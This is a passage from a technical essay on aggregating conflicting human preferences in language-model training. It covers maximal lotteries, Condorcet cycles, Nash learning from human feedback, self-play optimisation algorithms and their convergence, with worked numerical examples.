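Let $\pi'$ be the best policy for group $g$ that leaves no other group below its fallback. The other terms are then at least zero, so group $g$'s gain under $\pi^*$ is at least $\rho_g$ times its largest possible gain. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), this guarantees group 1 a utility of 0.6 and group 2 a utility of 0.4, the same utilities as the 60–40 lottery. C meets both guarantees and exceeds group 2's by 0.1.

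## The lottery that no rival policy beats

A policy with proportional shares can still lose to a rival policy. In the three-response example, a model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% loses to a model that always gives A. If people compare one response from each model and we split ties evenly, the model that always gives A wins 54% of the time. A maximal lottery is a policy that no rival beats in this way. It solves the minimax problem in which the imaginary opponent picks a rival policy instead of a group.

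### A game that always ends in a tie

The rule needs only the pooled comparisons. The margin of response $y$ over response $z$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ minus the share who prefer $z$:

$$M(y,z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y).$$

In the example, A has a margin of 0.2 over B, so B has a margin of −0.2 over A. If one policy draws its response from lottery $p$ and another from lottery $q$, the expected margin is $p^{\top} M q$, and the first policy wins a fraction $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 p^{\top} M q$ of the comparisons. The lottery $p$ is maximal if

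$$p^{\top} M q \ge 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } q.$$

Checking rivals that always give the same response is enough, because the margin against a rival that mixes responses is an average of the margins against those responses.

To see that a maximal lottery always exists, treat the margin as the first player's winnings in a game between two policies. A policy has an expected margin of zero against a copy of itself, because exchanging the two players reverses the sign but leaves the contest as it was. A player who reveals a lottery first therefore cannot secure more than zero, since the opponent can copy it. A player who moves second can copy too, and so can always secure at least zero. By von Neumann's theorem the order of play makes no difference, so

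$$\max_p \min_q\, p^{\top} M q \;=\; \min_q \max_p\, p^{\top} M q \;=\; 0.$$

The lottery that attains the maximum on the left never has a negative margin, so it is maximal. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. There is usually only one maximal lottery, and Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, note that this is always true when an odd number of people each rank the responses without ties.

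### Majorities and cycles

In the running example, 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, so A is a Condorcet winner. Any lottery that sometimes gives another response loses to a policy that always gives A. The only maximal lottery therefore gives A with probability 1, and group 2 gets a utility of zero. If group 1 shrinks to 49% of the population, B beats both other responses, so the maximal lottery always gives B and group 1 gets a utility of zero. The compromise C can appear only if the groups are exactly equal, when every margin is zero and every lottery is maximal.

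The lottery mixes responses when majorities go round in a circle. Suppose 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The margins are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Every single response loses to some other, so the policy has to mix them in a way that ties with each one:

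$$0.3\,p_B = 0.2\,p_C, \qquad 0.3\,p_A = 0.5\,p_C, \qquad 0.5\,p_B = 0.2\,p_A.$$

The first equation is for a rival that always gives A, and it balances B's losses to A against C's wins over A. The others do the same for rivals that always give B or always give C. The solution is A with probability 0.5, B with 0.2 and C with 0.3. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

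These probabilities are not proportional to group size. B is the favourite of 35% of people and appears 20% of the time, while C is the favourite of 25% and appears 30% of the time. If each group's favourite is worth 1, its second choice 0.5 and its last choice 0, the groups' average scores are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.55, from largest group to smallest. The rule randomises because the majority preferences form a cycle, and a minority benefits only if it is part of that cycle.

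In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that such a solution never makes a significant part of the population consistently unhappy. But in the running example, Group 2 is 40% of the population and gets its least favourite response every time.

How often the rule randomizes depends on how common cycles are. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites strong evidence that most real political elections have a Condorcet winner, in which case the maximal lottery always picks that winner, as majority rule would. Cycles become more likely with more options. In one simulation the paper cites, with 15 voters and a model of preferences common in political science, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with 50. A language model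 can choose among far more responses than that, but many of them are close variants, so the election figures are only a rough guide.

### Many inventors and several versions

Germain Kreweras described the idea at seminars in the early 1960s, in a version that counts only which option wins each pair. Peter Fishburn studied it in detail in 1984 and allowed the margin of each win to count. Political scientists, economists, mathematicians and computer scientists then rediscovered it, mostly without knowing of each other's work.

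The idea of a lottery that no rival policy beats reached machine learning through duelling bandits, a problem in which a learner repeatedly offers two options and observes only which one a user prefers. In 2015 Miroslav Dudík and colleagues called the solution the "von Neumann winner". Wang, Liu and Jin applied it to tasks involving a sequence of actions in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023). Swamy and colleagues prefer the term "minimax winner". Their approach is minimalist because it needs neither a reward model nor a separately trained opponent, and maximalist because it handles cyclic and noisy preferences. It needs no separate opponent because the game always has an equilibrium in which both players use the same lottery, so a single model can learn by playing against itself.

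The versions differ in how they turn a vote into a payoff, and in a cycle this affects the lottery a good deal.

| Payoff for beating a rival response | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any win | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The margin | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| The log odds of winning | 52% | 19% | 29% |
| The margin cubed | 78% | 5% | 17% |

Many developers replace each split vote with a single majority label, and so end up with the first row. The log odds are a natural choice because under the Bradley-Terry model they equal the difference in reward, so the game then has the same solution as ordinary reward maximisation.

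All four versions choose a Condorcet winner when there is one. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, worked out exactly which payoffs do. Let $\Psi(t)$ be the payoff when a fraction $t$ of people prefer the policy's response. If no pair is exactly tied, the game always selects the Condorcet winner if and only if

$$\Psi(t) \ge \Psi(\tfrac12) \ \text{ for } t \ge \tfrac12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12) \ \text{ for } t < \tfrac12.$$

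When there is no Condorcet winner, a natural alternative is to require a response from the Smith set, the smallest set of responses that each beat everything outside it. For a continuous payoff, guaranteeing this also requires $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12)$, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. Shi and colleagues take the results as a sign of robustness, because a learned preference model can misjudge the size of every majority and still lead to the Condorcet winner, as long as it correctly identifies which response each majority prefers. This is reassuring when the split is 70–30, but much less so when it is 51–49, because a small error could then reverse the majority.

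### The axioms behind the margin

The case for using plain margins rests on a theorem by Brandl and colleagues about two kinds of consistency. Population-consistency requires that if two separate populations would choose the same lottery, their union should be able to choose it too. Maximal lotteries have this property because the margins in the merged population are a weighted average of the margins in its parts, so a lottery whose margins are at least zero in both parts also has margins of at least zero in the merged population.

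The other axiom concerns near-duplicates. Responses are variants of each other if they sit next to each other in everybody's ranking, and adding a variant should not change the probabilities of unrelated responses. In the cycle above, if the model can word A in two ways, the two wordings together still get 50%. The proportional method of Kim and colleagues does not satisfy this axiom. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers can often find and merge exact copies before training, but that paraphrases and reordered versions of one answer are harder to remove and can distort a pooled reward. Maximal lotteries are guaranteed to avoid this problem only when the variants are neighbours in every ranking, so the guarantee does not hold if some people rank a third response between two wordings.

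Brandl and colleagues use a stronger form called composition-consistency, which also requires variants to divide their combined probability in the proportions the rule would choose if they were the only options. They prove that no rule without lotteries satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency, and that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that does. The theorem also assumes that small changes in the population have limited effects, that ties are rare, and that a lone voter choosing between two options gets the preferred one. They present the theorem as one resolution of the eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet. Population-consistency is the defining property of Borda's rule and similar scoring rules, and no rule without lotteries can both satisfy it and always choose the Condorcet winner.

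Brandl and Brandt later extended the theorem from fractions of a population to a finite number of voters. They also found that the theorem requires infinitely many possible options. If the number of options is finite, some other rules satisfy both axioms, although the lotteries they choose are still approximately maximal.

The demanding part of composition-consistency deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. When there are only two responses, population-consistency allows everything from majority rule to proportional shares, and composition-consistency rules out all but majority rule. Composition-consistency gives everyone a say in how a reply is worded. Picking a random person's favourite fails the axiom because only people whose favourite is a given reply influence its wording. Suppose a reply that draws on faith comes in two versions, and believers prefer one while the secular majority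 prefers the other. The axiom lets the majority choose, even though the reply mainly helps believers. A developer who thinks believers should decide has a reason to reject the axiom, and with it the theorem's argument for majority rule.

Maximal lotteries are also Pareto-efficient in a limited sense. If everybody prefers one response to another, the second gets probability zero. No other lottery is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody under all utilities consistent with their rankings. But under the utilities people actually have, another lottery could still be better for somebody and worse for nobody.

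*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives to the list of properties, but it holds only in a particular sense. How two lotteries compare depends only on how people compare the responses in them, and removing a response that has no probability doesn't change the chosen lottery. But if we remove C from the cycle, A gets all the probability, whereas before the probabilities of A and B were in a ratio of 5 to 2. The rule escapes Arrow's theorem because it always supplies a best lottery but doesn't rank all the others consistently.

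### The argument for replacing pooled rewards

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, argue that developers should replace RLHF with maximal lotteries. They prove that maximal lotteries are the target of Nash learning from human feedback and its variants. Their main example has five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But the Borda points are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so pooled training favours red. Without green, blue would win under both methods. Green is immediately below red in every ranking, so it is the kind of near-duplicate that composition-consistency guards against.

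The example shows that pooled training can depend on which inferior responses are in the data. It is less clear that blue is the better choice. If a first choice is worth 1, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0, red gives an average utility of 0.7 and everyone gets at least 0.5, while blue gives an average of 0.6 and two people get 0. With these utilities, red wins under both the weighted sum and maximin, as it does under pooled training. These utilities are assumed, however, and the three people who put blue first may detest red. Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat a departure from majority rule as a failure, but whether the majority should get its way is the question in dispute when groups conflict.

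Their argument about cycles is stronger. If three people rank red, blue and green in a perfect cycle, all three colours have the same Borda score. A small training error then gives one colour a slightly higher reward, and a policy with a weak KL penalty will almost always choose it. The maximal lottery chooses each colour one third of the time, and a small error in the votes changes these probabilities only slightly.

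### Jumps, intensity and the spread of preferences

Ties between two camps behave differently from cycles. Swamy and colleagues warn that when raters split evenly between two options, a slight error in a reward model determines which one the policy gives. The exact equilibrium has the same weakness. Cycles can also end abruptly, as these variations on the three-group example show.

| Share ranking A, B, C | Share ranking B, C, A | Share ranking C, A, B | A | B | C |
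|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 45% | 30% | 25% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 49% | 30% | 21% | 58% | 2% | 40% |
| 51% | 30% | 19% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Between the last two rows, A becomes a Condorcet winner and the probability of C falls from 40% to zero. Between the first two rows, 5% of people move from the ranking B, C, A to A, B, C. They now rank C last instead of second, yet the probability of C rises. C now beats A by less, so the lottery needs a higher probability of C to avoid losing to a rival that always gives A.

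Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, use a penalised version of the game that has exactly one equilibrium, which moves smoothly as the votes change. In the running example, suppose the payoff is the chance of winning and each player incurs a KL penalty for departing from a uniform reference policy. As group 1 shrinks from 51% to 49% of the population, A's probability falls from 36% to 31% with a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, and from 58% to 17% with $\beta = 0.01$. The penalty stabilises the policy by keeping it near the reference policy, so the fairness of the stable result depends on how fair the reference policy is.

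No penalty can make the rule sensitive to how much people care. Suppose three equal groups each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to the other two groups, and everybody's second choice is a bland reply worth 0.1. Two thirds of people prefer the bland reply to any given favourite, so it is a Condorcet winner and gets probability 1. A random choice among the three favourites would give every group an expected utility of one third, more than three times what the bland reply gives them. The maximal lottery therefore violates the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem, even though it meets the weaker standard based on rankings. If the bland reply were worth 0.9, it would be an excellent choice, but the comparisons, and therefore the lottery, would be the same.

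A third complaint is that the policy does not reflect the spread of opinion. Shi and colleagues examine a standard called preference matching, which requires the policy's probabilities to equal a target that represents the diversity of preferences. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, a natural target makes each response's probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, so that a 60–40 split between two responses produces a 60–40 policy. A rule that always gives the Condorcet winner cannot do this. Shi and colleagues report that giving up the Condorcet property and choosing a different payoff $\Psi$ does not solve the problem, because no smooth payoff that a developer could learn from pairwise preferences guarantees a unique equilibrium equal to the target, even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

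Ordinary reward training can reach this target in that idealised case, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$. The limitation therefore comes from the game rather than from preference data as such. It matters only to a developer who wants matching, and proportional shares have their own drawbacks when a good compromise exists.

### When the group shares are uncertain

Sensitivity to group shares is a practical problem, because the people who supply comparisons are rarely a perfect sample of the people who will use the model. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, respond by giving the adversary control over the shares as well as the rival. Let $M_g$ be the table of margins within group $g$, and let $w$ be a possible set of shares. A robust lottery solves

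$$\max_{p}\; \min_{w \in \mathcal{W}}\; \min_{q}\; p^{\top}\Big(\sum_g w_g M_g\Big)\, q,$$

where $\mathcal{W}$ contains every set of shares that the adversary can reach by moving at most a fraction $\rho$ of the population's weight from some groups to others. With $\rho = 0$ this is the ordinary maximal lottery. With $\rho = 1$ the adversary can put all the weight on one group, so the policy has to do as well as possible against the strongest rival in whichever group is worst for it. The formula thus combines the two minimax problems.

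In the running example, the results are as follows.

| $\rho$ | A | B | C | Group 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0.375 |
| 0.6 or more | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |

When $\rho$ is at most 0.1, group 1 remains at least half of the population whatever the adversary does, so uncertainty about the shares doesn't change the result. Larger values of $\rho$ protect group 2. The sudden jump also disappears. With $\rho$ fixed at 0.05, A's probability rises steadily from 0 to 100% as group 1's estimated share rises from 45% to 55%.

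The compromise C never appears, however. The strongest rival policy always gives A in group 1 and B in group 2, and C loses to it every time in both. A policy's guaranteed win rate in each group is therefore half the probability it gives that group's favourite, and C adds nothing to either guarantee. Yet always giving C would be better for group 1 than the coin toss and no worse for group 2. A robust lottery requires knowledge of who belongs to which group, as maximin does, but still doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

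The guaranteed win rate is also below 50%, the rate for a tie. The coin toss wins only 25% of comparisons in each group against that group's strongest rival. The first player can no longer ensure a tie by copying the adversary, because the adversary can pair each group with a different rival.

Khalaf and colleagues show that robust lotteries keep a version of the near-duplicate property but lose population-consistency when there are three or more options. The worst set of shares for a merged population is not always a mixture of the worst sets for its parts.

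They also give a formula for choosing $\rho$ when the shares come from a random sample. For two groups, 1,000 people and 95% confidence, the formula gives a radius of about 0.13, and the robust lottery in the example then picks A 88% of the time. That radius is very cautious, since the usual margin of error for a 60% share in a sample that size is about 0.03. Bias in who signs up could be a better reason for a large radius, but the formula does not measure it.

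In their experiments, the lottery chooses among whole chatbots instead of single responses. The researchers used votes from LMArena, a public site where people compare anonymous models, and grouped the voters by the language of their prompts. The ordinary maximal lottery put almost all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025. As $\rho$ grew, the lottery spread to several other models. On votes the researchers had held back, win rates rose in the worst-served groups, while the best-served groups did modestly worse. A second dataset, grouped by ethnicity, showed the same pattern. The language result probably reflects how well the models write Chinese, Polish or Russian as well as differences in taste, so it is weaker evidence about groups that want different things.

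### Setting a target for each group

A more flexible approach is to decide in advance what record against rivals would be acceptable. Kush Bhatia and colleagues proposed this in 2020, in *Preference Learning Along Multiple Criteria*, for problems where people judge options on several criteria at once. They built on David Blackwell's theory of games with more than one kind of payoff. The developer picks a target set $S$ of acceptable win rates and looks for the lottery whose results stay closest to it whatever the rival:

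$$\min_{p}\; \max_{q}\; \mathrm{dist}\big(v(p,q),\, S\big),$$

where $v(p,q)$ lists the win rate of $p$ against $q$ on each criterion. They call the solution the Blackwell winner. With one criterion and a target of at least one half, it is the maximal lottery. In a user study on autonomous driving, they report, people preferred the Blackwell winner overall to the von Neumann winner.

The same mathematics works if each criterion is a group's preferences. If the target is a win rate of at least one half in every group, and distance is measured by the largest shortfall, the solution is again the robust lottery with $\rho = 1$. In the running example, a developer could instead ask for a win rate of at least 30% in group 1 and 20% in group 2. The only lottery that meets this target against every rival gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. The two guarantees can never add up to more than 50%, so once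 the targets reach that total, raising one group's target means lowering the other's. The pairwise comparisons give no reason to prefer one division to another.

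## Training a policy towards the equilibrium

With three responses, solving a few equations is enough to find the maximal lottery. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about $10^{470}$ different responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can list the margins between them. Training has to approach the equilibrium by sampling responses, comparing them and adjusting the policy.

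### The preference model and the penalised game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) named the approach NLHF in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They replace the reward model with a preference model, a network that reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that the first response is preferred, $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$. To build it, they prompt a language model to choose the better of two responses, then train it on human comparisons.

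A preference model can represent cycles because it doesn't give each response a single score. With unlimited data, its estimates also don't depend on which other responses are in the dataset, whereas a fitted reward still depends on them. But like a pooled reward, it has no variable for who made the comparison.

Two policies then play a game in which the first receives

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

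The second receives the same expression with the roles exchanged. Each player gains what the other loses through the KL penalty, so the two payoffs always add up to 1. At the equilibrium both players use the policy that satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi^*)/\beta\big).$$

This is the RLHF formula with the reward replaced by a response's win rate against the policy itself. The table gives the solutions, with a uniform reference policy, for the three-group cycle in which A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40.

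| $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 21% | 28% |
| No penalty | 50% | 20% | 30% |

The penalty weakens the guarantee against rivals. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that always gives A beats the equilibrium policy 52% of the time. The always-A policy is still not a better choice in the penalised game, because it is further from the reference policy.

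The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique. Suppose two policies $p$ and $q$ both satisfy the formula. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

$$\beta \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = P(y \succ p) - P(y \succ q) + \text{a constant}.$$

Now multiply both sides by $p(y) - q(y)$ and add up over all responses. The left side becomes $\beta\,[\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\|p)]$. The right side becomes

$$P(p \succ p) - P(p \succ q) - P(q \succ p) + P(q \succ q) = \tfrac12 - 1 + \tfrac12 = 0.$$

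Both divergences must therefore be zero, so $p$ and $q$ are the same policy. Munos and colleagues prove the more general version, which also rules out equilibria in which the two players use different policies.

They argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better than reward maximisation. Their example, like that of Maura-Rivero and colleagues, is a nearly even cycle among three responses, so the argument doesn't apply to two groups that split 60–40.

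Munos and colleagues also show that the two objectives can differ even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and the policy has to give the first twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two in that ratio gives an average reward of 0.73, which is higher than the third response's 0.69. But people prefer the third response to the mixture 50.5% of the time. A KL penalty can have a similar effect to this constraint, because it discourages some mixtures.

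### One player is enough

Swamy and colleagues prove that training a single model is enough to find an equilibrium. The more obvious method, training two models against each other, doubles the memory required and is often unstable. The second model is unnecessary because two identical copies that use the same learning rule get the same payoff against each other, so they make the same update and remain identical after every round.

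Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) samples several responses from the current policy and has a preference model compare each pair. Each response's reward is the proportion of its comparisons that it wins. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy.

The simplest suitable learning rule is multiplicative weights:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(s\,P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)}{Z_t},$$

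where $s$ is the step size and $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here is one update for the three-group cycle, starting from a uniform policy with $s = 1$.

| Response | Win rate against the uniform policy | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.50 + 0.65 + 0.40)/3 = 0.517 | 1.676 | 33.9% |
| B | (0.35 + 0.50 + 0.75)/3 = 0.533 | 1.705 | 34.4% |
| C | (0.60 + 0.25 + 0.50)/3 = 0.450 | 1.568 | 31.7% |

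B gains the most, although the maximal lottery gives it only 20%. B does well at first because it beats C easily and the uniform policy often gives C. As C becomes rarer, B loses this advantage and A does better. Later, A becomes common enough for C to recover.

A language model can't calculate $Z_t$, which involves every possible response. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, avoid this in an algorithm called SPPO. They take logarithms of the update rule, which turns it into a target for each response, and train the policy to minimise the squared error:

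$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - s\big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\big)\Big)^2.$$

The estimated win rate $\hat P$ comes from comparing a few sampled responses with each other. The formula replaces $\log Z_t$ with $s/2$, which is a close approximation in the worked update, where the exact value is 0.5006 and the approximation is 0.5. A response that wins half its comparisons keeps its probability, and one that wins more becomes more likely. DPO controls only the gap between the preferred response and the rejected one, so it can widen the gap without making the preferred response more likely.

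### The average policy and the last policy

In the example, every update moves the policy further from the maximal lottery $p^*$, unless the policy started there. Because $p^*$ ties with every policy in this cycle, one update changes $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\pi_t)$ by $\log Z_t - s/2$. $Z_t$ is the average of $\exp(sP(y \succ \pi_t))$ over the policy's responses, and an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The change is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when the policy is already at $p^*$.

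With very small steps, the policy repeats almost exactly the same loop. The probability of A ranges from about 32% to 68%, B from 8% to 37%, and C from 15% to 48%. Their averages over a complete loop are 50%, 20% and 30%, which is the maximal lottery. The guarantees for SPO and SPPO concern this kind of average. For SPPO, the average policy's distance from equilibrium, measured by how much a rival policy could gain against it, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. The proof assumes the model can represent every update exactly.

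A developer usually deploys the last model rather than the average policy. To use the average policy, the developer would have to keep every version and pick one at random for each reply, or train another model to imitate that mixture. Averaging the versions' parameters takes fewer resources, but it doesn't generally average their response probabilities. If the developer deploys the last model, the group that likes C best could get its favourite 15% or 48% of the time, depending on when training stopped.

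Nash-MD, the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, makes the last policy converge. Before each update, it mixes the current policy with the reference policy:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-s\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{s\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(s\,P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big).$$

The mixture is both the starting point for the update and the opponent. With $s = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first update is the same as in the table, because the policy starts at the reference policy. Before the second, the mixing step moves the probabilities from 33.9%, 34.4% and 31.7% to 33.8%, 34.3% and 31.9%. These small pulls counteract the outward drift. If the steps shrink at the right rate, then after $T$ updates

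$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}.$$

This theorem is more useful as a guide to design than as a guarantee for a real model. It assumes that the algorithm can set each response's probability separately. The paper's experiments used $\beta = 0.008$ and 10,000 updates, for which the bound is 12.5. Reducing the bound to 1 would take about 125,000 updates, and even a bound of 1 would allow a policy far from the equilibrium.

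Plain self-play in the penalised game can also converge, but Munos and colleagues note that the guaranteed speed of convergence depends on the smallest probability the reference policy gives any response, which is extremely small for a language model. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (Munos, Piot and colleagues, 2024) extends the penalised game to multi-turn conversations and proves convergence when the preferences are known.

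Later methods mostly aim for the same penalised equilibrium but try to reach it more easily or quickly. INPO samples pairs of responses from the current policy and fits the difference between their log probabilities, so it doesn't need a separate win-rate estimate for each response. EGPO uses the extragradient method, which takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using those win rates. In the cycle with $s = 1$ and no penalty, one loop close to the equilibrium takes about 73 updates. Plain updates widen the loop by about 31% each time, while extragradient updates narrow it by about 24%. But each extragradient update needs two rounds of comparisons.

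### Rivals that the model never samples

Convergence proofs often assume that the algorithm knows all the preferences, but in practice it learns only about the responses it samples. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which INPO takes exponentially long to learn about a response that could beat the current policy, because the model almost never produces it. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.01$, the paper's bound implies that INPO has at least a 90% chance of still being far from the equilibrium after 1.8 billion samples. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bound is too weak to matter. The problem therefore arises when the penalty is small, which is also when the equilibrium is closest to the maximal lottery.

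This could matter for minorities, because if the model never samples a response, such as one that expresses traditional values, self-play can't reveal that people prefer it.

Nan and colleagues propose ENPO, which trains an additional explorer policy to find opponents that the data cover poorly. ENPO compares the explorer's responses with those of earlier policies, estimates how often each wins against the current policy, and updates the policy. An extra term keeps exploration from destabilising training. The method removes the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$. In a second version, the regret (the total distance from equilibrium over all rounds) grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but this version relies on extra calculations that are hard to do for a language model. The version they tested on a language model replaces the search for informative opponents with an approximation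 that needs less computation.

### More opponents and more cautious players

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* that training against a single opponent gives too narrow a view of people's preferences. Their method trains each policy against a population of opponents and penalizes it for moving away from the reference policy. A varied population may make training more robust and expose weaknesses that a single opponent would not. But it does not necessarily change how the method settles conflicts between preferences. If all players have the same judge and each player's payoff is its average win rate, then at a symmetric equilibrium all the opponents use the same policy. A player's average win rate is then its win rate against that one policy, so the result is the two-player equilibrium.

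*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) changes the payoff instead. Its players maximise a risk-adjusted win rate, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In the cycle, each response wins 50% of comparisons against the maximal lottery, but at worst A wins 40% (against C), B wins 35% (against A) and C wins 25% (against B). A cautious player therefore gives A more often.

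This form of caution guards against particular rival responses, not against serving a group badly. Horwitz and colleagues also allow caution over prompts, sampled responses and groups of annotators, though their main analysis concerns the rival's responses. Caution over groups can make the result depend on where training starts. Suppose each response's payoff is its win rate in whichever group likes it less, and there is no KL penalty. In the running example, if the rival always gives A, A gets 0.5 for a tie and the other responses get 0, because group 1 always prefers A to them. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so always giving any one of the three is an equilibrium.

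With an adjustment for risk, the two players' payoffs need not add up to 1. For example, if a response is equally likely to win or lose, and each player counts only the worst half of the outcomes, both score 0. Horwitz and colleagues show that the players are still scored identically when the risk concerns the rival's responses, so one model can still play against itself. However, their guarantee of fast convergence holds only if the KL penalty outweighs a term that depends on the risk measure.

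### Different judges for different players

If groups that disagree each get their own player and judge, the developer ends up with two policies and still has to choose a default. Suppose group 1 judges the first player's responses in the running example and group 2 judges the second's. The first player will always give A and the second will always give B. Each wins every comparison according to its own judge, so their payoffs add up to 2 instead of 1.

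Several guarantees also fail when a game is not constant-sum. For example, if the population in the three-group cycle judges the first player and a population with exactly opposite preferences judges the second, three pairs of responses become equilibria.

| First player | Second player | Each player's win rate according to its own judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 65% |
| B | C | 75% |
| C | A | 60% |

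In a constant-sum game, every equilibrium gives the first player the same payoff, but here the payoffs differ. The outcome also depends on whether the players choose the same equilibrium. If the first player follows the first row and the second player follows the second row, A meets C and each player wins only 40% of the time according to its own judge. An equilibrium policy therefore no longer guarantees winning at least half of comparisons against every rival.

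The argument that one model is enough also fails, because two copies with different judges will make different updates. When the judges differ, many learning rules whose average policies approach an equilibrium in a constant-sum game guarantee only the weaker coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would have done better on average by giving one fixed response throughout. In the game with a KL penalty, the terms in the uniqueness proof no longer cancel, and what remains depends on how much the judges disagree. The equilibrium is still unique if the penalty is large enough to outweigh this disagreement.

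*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) studies a version with many players. Each player is a model that has its own preference data and can observe other models' current policies. The result depends on which policy each model must stay close to and which policy it tries to beat.

In a network form of NLHF, each model is trained to beat the policies it observes while staying close to its own fixed reference policy. The models can settle on different policies, and the equilibrium is unique if every model's $\beta$ is above 0.5. That is a heavy penalty, since win rates only range from 0 to 1. In the ordinary game on the three-group cycle, for example, $\beta = 0.5$ gives a policy with 35% A, 35% B and 30% C, which is close to the uniform reference policy. For any weights, the weighted average of the models' policies is approximately a maximal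 lottery for a population with the same weights, so the process does not determine how much each group should count.

The models can act as a group if each stays close to an average of the policies it observes. In one of Vojnović's examples, one model has 25% of the influence in the network and the other two have 37.5% each. The first model strongly prefers one response, with a reward of 6, while the other two mildly prefer another, with a reward of 1. If the models try to beat a fixed policy, the first response wins because its weighted reward is 1.5, against 0.75 for the other. If they try to beat each other, the second response wins. A win rate can exceed one half by at most one half, so the first model's preference contributes at most 0.125, while the other two together contribute about 0.17.

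The same models can therefore follow a weighted sum of utilities or a rule based on pairwise comparisons, depending on what seems like a technical detail. A model's influence depends on how much weight other models give it, directly and indirectly, and a smaller $\beta$ increases that influence. Neither factor need be related to the size of the group whose preferences the model represents.

### What the experiments measured

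A policy can have a good average win rate and still serve one group poorly. In the running example, a policy that always gives A beats a uniform reference policy 57% of the time overall, but its win rate is 83% in group 1 and 17% in group 2.

The first NLHF experiments measured only average performance. Munos and colleagues trained small T5X language models to summarise Reddit posts. Their three-billion-parameter preference model predicted human choices slightly better than a reward model of the same size (peak accuracy of about 78% versus 76%). The researchers then varied how much of the reference policy they mixed into the opponent. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between self-play and keeping the opponent close to the data.

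The table shows how often each model beat one trained by ordinary RLHF. The training judge's figures include the KL penalties. PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model, served as a separate judge.

| Weight of the reference policy in the opponent | Training judge | PaLM 2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 76.9% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 75.2% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 74.4% | 56.1% |
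| 75% | 34.0% | 28.4% |
| 100% | 16.7% | 14.8% |

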